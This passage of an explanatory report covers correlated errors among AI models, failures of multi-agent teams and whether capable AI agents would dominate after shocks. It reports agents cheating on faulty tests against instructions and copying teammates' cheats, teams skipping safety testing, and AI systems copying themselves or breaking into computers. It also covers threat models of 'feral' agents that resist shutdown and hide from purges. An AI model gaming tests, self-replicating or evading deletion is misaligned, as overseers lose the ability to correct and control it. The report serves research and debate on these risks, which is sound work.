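A more serious objection is that both measures assume a model that gets a question wrong is equally likely to choose any wrong option. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others. If models that miss a question choose one wrong option 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time, two independent models that both miss it would give the same answer 66% of the time, which is more than the average on Helm. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that better models may tend to choose wrong answers that are closer to correct.

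Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for tempting options by estimating chance agreement from other models' answers to the same questions. They also used a file-compression program to measure how much structure two models' writing shared. Across 38 models, pairs whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers, so tempting options can't explain all of the overlap. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for their differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar accuracy.

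The human answer key can also be flawed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two quite different kinds of AI judge made the same errors, but could not rule out that unstated marking conventions or disagreement among the human raters explained this.

The cause of a shared error may not matter much to someone relying on the models. If one model checks another's medical advice, it will miss a mistake they both make, whether the mistake came from similar training or from a plausible wrong answer.

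Models whose mistakes are more alike can still fail together less often if they make fewer mistakes. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on 30% of questions and give the same wrong answer to half of those, while two strong models are both wrong on 6% and give the same wrong answer to three-quarters of those. The weak pair makes the same mistake on 15% of questions and the strong pair on 4.5%. In a job market that Kim and colleagues simulated, greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Firms hired the best-suited applicants when they used the newest models, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of models chosen at random.

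Copies of a single model offer the least protection. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten agents running on the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. As a group they were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent working alone.

### When everyone gets the same bad information

When agents react in the same way, they can steady a system or upset it, depending on whether their information is right. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market for a single asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They replaced some or all of the traders who placed random orders with AI traders. The more AI traders there were, the more closely the price followed the true value, even when that value changed suddenly.

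The researchers then gave every AI trader the same false commentary, which claimed that the figure for the asset's true value was 25 to 30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times its baseline. The share of their orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% under neutral commentary to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A population of animals is harmed in the same way when all its members follow one misleading cue.

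It is less certain whether greater capability makes this worse. In a separate experiment with seven models, Ross and colleagues found that pairs of more capable models reacted more alike, even after setting aside the correct response to a mispriced asset. Averaging the reactions of any number of such models would remove only about half of the unwanted variation. But only three models traded in the misinformed market, too few to establish a trend with capability. The commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower value, so the models were partly doing as instructed.

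A little variety can help even copies of the same model. In an experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each group of nine agents had to divide its requests between two options. A group could complete all eight jobs only if it sent at least six requests to the first option and at least two to the second. When all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, 17 of 24 groups sent every request to the first option and completed six jobs. The other seven groups sent almost no requests to the first option and completed two to four jobs. When each agent in a group saw a different number, nine groups completed all eight jobs, although the overall share of requests going to each option hardly changed. This variation in how agents respond is close to what ecologists call response diversity.

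### How groups of agents fail

Agents increasingly work in teams, and three studies from October and November 2026 found that a team can do worse than a single agent running on the same model.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Only 7% of agents cheated in this way when working alone. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94% cheated. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record cheated.

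Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents where each agent could see six neighbours' work. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the agents cheated.

Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models in Vaid's experiments, never cheated. When shown a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It resisted a disturbance that led other models to cheat, though its capability may not be the reason. Vaid suggests that differences in training could explain the result, and cites another study in which the earlier Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All of Vaid's tasks involved programming, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

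In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a team of AI agents did worse than a single agent because nobody on the team took responsibility for the whole job. Each built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch nearly all cases while keeping the average cost low, which was impossible, so the agents had to choose between the two goals. The team, made up of one manager and eight programmers, caught fewer cases. Its members were less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to fix a danger if they found one. These differences accounted for most of the gap.

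Capability did not predict the size of the gap. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, had the largest gap on the sepsis task, 59 percentage points, while two weaker models lost five points or less. When the agents built a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points, and the others lost between 12 and 17. Missing more sepsis cases also saved money, so a team's lower safety score did not mean it was less competent.

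The third study, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), tested agents that serve different people. It gave between four and sixteen researchers an agent each and a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single Opus 5 agent that coordinated everyone's jobs. For the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. The stronger model did better in both arrangements, but teams of Opus 5 agents did no better than a single Sonnet 5 coordinator. Many agents in the larger teams never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

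The remedies that worked were fairly simple, but similar-looking ones often failed:

| Problem | What worked | What helped less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents copy a cheat | Warnings from honest agents. The number of cheaters among 80 agents fell from 61 to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two | Marking the cheat as rejected |
| Nobody checks that the whole program is safe | A safety lead who can change any part of it, plus a written safety specification | Group chats, and having agents review one another's work |
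| Nobody sets priorities for a shared budget | A team lead told to rank jobs by value. Teams of four and eight then beat the single coordinator | A lead without that instruction |
| Agents complete a group order before reading their messages | Blocking the order until the agent has read them. With Opus 5, 73% of failed runs then succeeded | Letting only a lead complete the order. This did about as well as simply trying again, at 47% against 46% |

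A remedy can fail if it comes too late. In one of Vaid's experiments, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had not yet been labelled in the record, but 82% did if it had already been recorded as accepted. Instructions can also make up for weak coordination. In a simulated clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent not to put off urgent patients, to act on information from relatives and to book before ending a call. The success rate of the Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single coordinator.

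Someone had to find out what was going wrong before choosing these remedies. The clinic's booking rules, for example, would not have helped the agents who ordered food before reading their messages. A group facing an unfamiliar problem may not have time to diagnose it first.

### Which shocks have researchers tried?

The individual tests include broken tools, changed data formats, reworded instructions, dishonest suppliers and failed deliveries. The market simulation adds sudden changes in value and a coordinated false story. The group studies mostly involve ordinary work, and the disturbance is a teammate's cheating or competition for a resource.

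A developer could foresee most of these problems, and recent models may have been trained on similar ones. Rabanser and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks or larger changes such as a redesigned database. None of the tests combined several severe disturbances over a long period, or removed the chips, electricity and people that keep an agent running. The disturbances tested are more like the hard winters and local fires that a species survives many times than like a mass extinction.

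A better test of the link between capability and robustness would use a disturbance that the developers did not know about in advance. Researchers would run strong and weak models many times each with and without the disturbance, then compare how much performance each model lost and later regained.

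## Should capable AI agents be expected to dominate after a shock?

A pandemic, a long power failure or a war could take away the chips, electricity or human staff that AI agents rely on. One evolutionary argument is that capable agents would still fare better than people, because they can adapt and multiply much faster.

Whether capable AI agents would dominate after a shock depends on what it cut off. Today's most capable agents need huge amounts of electricity, chips from very few factories, and people to keep both supplied. They could still end up with a great deal of control, but one of the most detailed accounts of how this might happen doesn't involve a shock.

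### The argument from natural selection

The best-known version of the argument comes from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection isn't limited to living things. It needs only variation, inheritance and differences in how fast variants spread, three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out.
2. AI agents will meet all three. There will be many agents with different goals and abilities, developers will base new ones on old ones, and some will spread more widely than others.
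3. Companies and armed forces compete, so they will hand more and more decisions to whichever agents get results. Those that hold back will lose ground.
4. Agents that deceive people, gain power and are hard to switch off will tend to spread, even if nobody meant to build them that way.
5. Agents will eventually outperform people at almost everything and evolve far faster, so people could lose control.

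Hendrycks calls the traits in the fourth step "selfish", meaning they help an agent's information spread at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. For example, a company will hesitate to switch off an agent that runs half its daily operations, which makes that agent more likely to be running next year than one that is easy to remove.

None of these steps involves a shock. To conclude that agents would dominate after one, we also have to assume that whatever helps them spread in ordinary competition would get them through a catastrophe. The fossil record casts doubt on this assumption, since a wide geographic range protected marine animals much less in mass extinctions than in ordinary times. Hendrycks does give two reasons why agents might survive. A varied population of agents would be less likely to share one fatal weakness, and an AI can make perfect copies of itself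 as backups.

### Surviving, recovering and taking control

"Dominating after a shock" could mean surviving it, recovering from it faster than rivals, or ending up in control of resources. An agent could manage one of these without the others. For example, a model stored on a disk in a disused mine would survive almost any shock but do nothing until someone loaded it onto a working computer.

Fast recovery doesn't guarantee control either. Suppose a disaster destroyed 99% of the world's AI computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, replacing the lost capacity would take almost four years. That estimate is optimistic, because the growth depended on chip factories, power stations and construction crews that such a disaster would probably damage too. If people had lost much less,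 they would have years to decide what to rebuild.

Agents could also run nearly everything after a shock without being in control. If a company used them to reopen ports and could still redirect or replace them, the company, not the agents, would have gained control. In *The Resource Frame* (AI Prospects), Eric Drexler argues that AI is better understood as a pool of abilities that people can combine and direct than as a creature with its own aims, which is how he thinks people too readily picture it.

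### Does selection act on AI agents as it does on organisms?

Agents would be more likely to take control for themselves if selection had given them a drive to survive and acquire resources, as it has with many animals. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Yet many breeds are docile, because people killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding. The traits that selection produces therefore depend on who controls reproduction.

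| | Wild animals | Commercial AI agents | AI agents copying themselves without supervision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is copied | Genes | Model parameters, code and training methods | The agent's files and instructions |
| What varies | Mutations and new combinations of genes | Mostly changes that developers make on purpose, some borrowed from rivals | Copying errors and changes that the agents make |
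| What decides which variants remain | Survival and reproduction | Choices by developers, customers and regulators | Which copies can find computers and avoid deletion |

Drexler adds that training adjusts a model's parameters to make it better at tasks and doesn't reward the model's own survival. Developers also keep useful parts of failed attempts and share ideas between unrelated systems, whereas a bat can't inherit a bird's wing.

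Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about the last column. They call such agents "feral" and expect that many generations of unsupervised competition could produce agents that resist being switched off. They also warn that a domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, since an army could breed one to kill.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels doubt that AI will stay domesticated. Their paper *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They think a breeder scenario could turn into an ecosystem one. Breeding cows for milk doesn't affect whether farmers can control them. But developers select AI for greater cognitive ability, which could make it better at deceiving people and escaping control, according to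 the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming any harder to control. This is a good reason to doubt that ability automatically brings a wish to escape. It is less reassuring about agents that can write software and spend money, because those abilities would help an agent escape if it did acquire that aim.

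Testing may also miss dangerous traits. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) points out that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. If an agent does something catastrophic once in every 100,000 tasks, a trial of 10,000 would miss the problem about 90% of the time, but ten million tasks in real use would produce about 100 catastrophes. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders didn't understand genetics either. But a breeder's mistake affects one litter at first, while a developer can release the same faulty model to millions of people in a day.

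They also disagree about how close AI is to going feral. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which they broke into computers to make unauthorised copies. But a population of copies can evolve only if the copies also differ in ways that their own copies inherit, and if enough of them keep running.

*The Inevitable Evolution of AI Agents* describes a hypothetical agent that starts with $50, earns $40 from a programming job and spends $30 on computing. Once it has more than $150, it sets up a copy with some of the money and a list of lessons learned. The essay acknowledges that agents can't yet support themselves like this, and every business in Andon Labs' short real-world test lost money. But an agent running on stolen computing power wouldn't need to make a profit.

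*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that regulators can't use the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. Nobody can yet say exactly how much copying, variation and independence would make a group of agents feral.

### How quickly could agents adapt to a changed world?

*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, complained that Hendrycks's argument was entirely verbal and asked for a formal model. Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) has since modelled one part of the problem, how fast different kinds of population adapt after their environment changes.

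In a simple version of their model, each generation is either wet or dry. Some individuals prepare for wet conditions and the rest for dry ones, and only those who prepared correctly reproduce. If a share f of the lineage prepares for wet conditions and the chance of a wet generation is p, then the average growth the lineage loses by preparing badly, on a logarithmic scale, is

loss = p × ln(p / f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − f))

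The loss is zero when f equals p. Suppose a shock raises the share of wet generations from 50% to 80%. A lineage that still divides its members evenly would typically grow about 18% less per generation than one that switches to an 80–20 split. After ten generations, it would be about 15% as large.

Lo and Zhao compare three ways of closing this gap:

- **Natural selection alone** can take arbitrarily long if well-adapted individuals were rare to begin with.
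- **Inherited learning** removes that delay, because individuals improve and pass on what they have learned.
- **Self-directed search** is faster still, provided learning is effective enough. Agents generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best.

This supports Hendrycks's claim that AI agents could adapt much faster than organisms. But if agents judge their variants against the wrong target, trying more variants only brings them to the wrong behaviour sooner. In the example, agents whose test still assumed equal odds would settle on an even split and score very well. Natural selection could eventually correct this, because it acts on actual growth rather than test scores, but it might be slow.

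A test designed before a shock is most likely to be out of date when the shock comes. The populations in the model also always have what they need to reproduce, so the model covers how they recover but not whether AI agents would have the electricity to start recovering.

### What the agents need to keep running

The largest AI data centres use as much electricity as cities. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest in November was the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computers. Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Abilene site about 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

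Backup generators could not easily replace a supply of this size for long. A diesel generator produces roughly 4 kilowatt-hours per litre, so running New Carlisle's computers for a day would take about 6 million litres, or some 200 large tanker loads. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that plans for the largest AI campuses include their own off-grid power. This would protect them from a grid failure, but they would still need fuel, spare parts and staff.

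Running a few agents takes much less power than running a whole data center. A server with eight AI chips draws about 10 kilowatts, which a farm's generator could supply, and it can run a capable model if someone has a copy of one. Some agents could therefore survive a disaster that stopped companies from serving millions of users or training new models.

The hardware is also concentrated in a few places. North America accounts for 80% of the power capacity of the giant planned data centres that Uptime Intelligence identified in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site in Horinger, China, has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, mainly in Taiwan, and relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

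Robots may eventually do much of the maintenance that people do now. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that the best general-purpose language model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts in a simulated test.

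Both results are impressive, but neither robot had to repair a damaged power station. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to drive a robot's joints directly, and that they can't control humanoid robots without a controller trained beforehand. A researcher interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* explains that a robot typically learns a task after a person has performed it by remote control hundreds of times. That works well for routine jobs, but many repairs after a disaster would be unfamiliar, and the robots would need spare parts too. The same researcher admits wildly underestimating what robots could do, so the need for human maintenance may shrink quickly.

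### Who would be hit first?

Nobody has tested AI agents against disasters on this scale, so the table below is an inference from what agents, people and simpler software need. "Simpler software" means programs such as a spreadsheet or a pump controller, which follow fixed rules on ordinary computers.

| Shock | AI agents depend on | People depend on | Simpler software depends on | Hit first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
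| Pandemic | Staff at power plants, data centres and suppliers | Their health, medical care and food deliveries | Some of the same staff, but much less equipment | People |
| Long power failure | A large, constant supply and working networks | Water pumps, refrigeration, heating and hospitals | A small supply, often from a battery | AI agents in the affected area, once backup power runs out |
| Break in chip supply | New chips for growth and replacements | Chips in cars, phones and medical equipment | Older, more widely available chips | Companies expanding their AI capacity |
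| Shared software flaw | A few model families, cloud services and common code | Services that use the faulty software | The faulty code, if the program contains it | Every system with the flaw, whether or not it uses AI |
| Financial crash | Investment and paying customers | Jobs, savings and public services | Very little money once installed | AI companies that need new funding, and people who lose their jobs |
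| Legal shutdown | Permission to operate, payment accounts and known sites | Services that the agents provided | Little, if the law doesn't cover it | Agents that large companies host |

Agents have the clearest early advantage in a pandemic, because a human virus can't infect them and employers would want work done without contact between people. But if too many power-plant workers or technicians fell ill, the agents would fail as well. In a long power failure, the order is nearly reversed. A person can live for days without electricity, while an agent stops the moment its computer does. (It can start again when the power returns, which a person who dies can't.)

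A break in chip supply would reduce computing capacity slowly. If 10% of chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, about 59% would still work after five years and 35% after ten. Existing agents would keep running and might become more valuable, but their number couldn't grow much.

A shared software flaw could cause failures much faster. Attackers who found a way to disable one popular model could stop every agent running on it within hours. Using several models would help, but the benefit would be limited because strong models tend to make similar mistakes.

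A financial crash could help or hurt AI agents. Companies under pressure might replace workers with cheaper agents, but the firm supplying the agents might go bankrupt if it had borrowed heavily to build data centres. Agents on a small, fully paid-for server would be more likely to survive than more capable ones that depended on constant investment.

Capable agents may therefore do better in some disasters and worse in others, much as inventiveness seems to protect birds from habitat loss but not from hunting. A war could cut off power, chips and legal permission at once.

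A legal shutdown would work well against agents in large data centres, whose owners and addresses are known. It would be harder to enforce against copies on private computers, and it could select for copies that can hide. Suppose a million unauthorised copies are running and 100 of them can hide. A purge deletes 99.9% of the ordinary copies and half of those that can hide, leaving about 1,000 and 50 respectively. If the survivors all multiply at the same rate and the authorities repeat the purge, about 96% of the remaining copies will be able to hide.

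This is how antibiotics produce resistant bacteria, and both sides of the debate accept that it could happen with feral AI. Boudry still expects a long arms race rather than a takeover. Computer viruses have evaded defences for decades without causing a truly catastrophic failure, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Boudry concedes that humans drove several large mammals to extinction in the last ice age. This exception matters because humans are unusually intelligent, but Boudry answers that feral agents, unlike early humans, would face opposition from capable AI.

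### Advantages that no animal has

AI agents could be much harder to eliminate than organisms because a company can restore a deleted agent from a backup, while an extinct species can't return. If a disaster had a 10% chance of destroying each of three backup sites, and the sites failed independently, the chance of losing all three would be only 0.1%. The backup still needs a working computer, though, because a model file can't build the hardware it runs on, unlike a seed, which contains the machinery to start growing.

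Agents can also multiply by being copied, which Hendrycks contrasts with the nine months of pregnancy and roughly 20 years of upbringing that each new adult human requires. After a shock, a single trained agent could be running on all the surviving computers within hours or days, but this would be of little use if too few computers survived.

Finally, developers and agents can redesign software deliberately instead of waiting for useful mutations. For example, Anthropic and its partner Theorem report in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude, Anthropic's AI, wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Verifying a single operating-system kernel once took 20 person-years.

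Such proofs could make a shared software flaw much less likely, but they cover only the properties someone has specified. Software that can't crash from a memory error can still carry out a harmful instruction. Hospitals and water companies can use the same libraries, so the benefits aren't limited to AI agents.

Several weaknesses offset these advantages. Hendrycks expects variety to make the AI population resilient, but copying the best model everywhere reduces variety. The easier a successful agent is to copy, the more likely most agents are to share a flaw. Agents also depend on human institutions. Without courts, banks and police, an agent with a million dollars in an account might have no way to enforce a contract or stop someone from taking its servers.

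If a shock destroyed most of today's agents, AI might still regain its place in the economy. But different systems could fill that role, such as smaller models from previously little-known developers, just as new kinds of giant animals evolved after mass extinctions.

### Control without a shock

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even without a disaster or an AI plotting against them. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI filled most of these roles, the people in charge would have less reason to meet everyone else's needs.

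Competition could drive the change, because a company that checks every decision its AI makes may be slower than a rival that doesn't, and so lose business. Companies that profit from AI could then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for voters to slow the process. A government that got most of its revenue from AI profits would also depend less on its citizens' work, and might become less willing to represent them.

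In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain well off but have little say in what the economy produces. In their more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and even necessities become unaffordable. In the past, a society that failed to support its people would eventually collapse because it relied on them. That limit might disappear if machines did the work.

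Companies that are fragile in a shock can still come to dominate the economy if shocks are rare. Suppose companies that leave most decisions to AI start with 5% of the economy and grow by 20% a year, while all other companies grow by 5%. The first group would have half of the economy after about 22 years. If a disaster destroyed half of that group's business along the way and left the others untouched, it would delay this by only about five years.

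Frequent shocks could change the outcome. If a disaster of this kind struck every five years, the AI-run companies would lose slightly more ground each time than they had gained, and would never reach half. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. A long break in chip supply, or a law that many countries enforced, could interrupt it.

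But such a break would also hurt people who depended on AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and individuals to invest less in human skills once they think AI will take over the work. If a power failure then stopped the agents, too few people might still know how to run a hospital or repair the grid without them.
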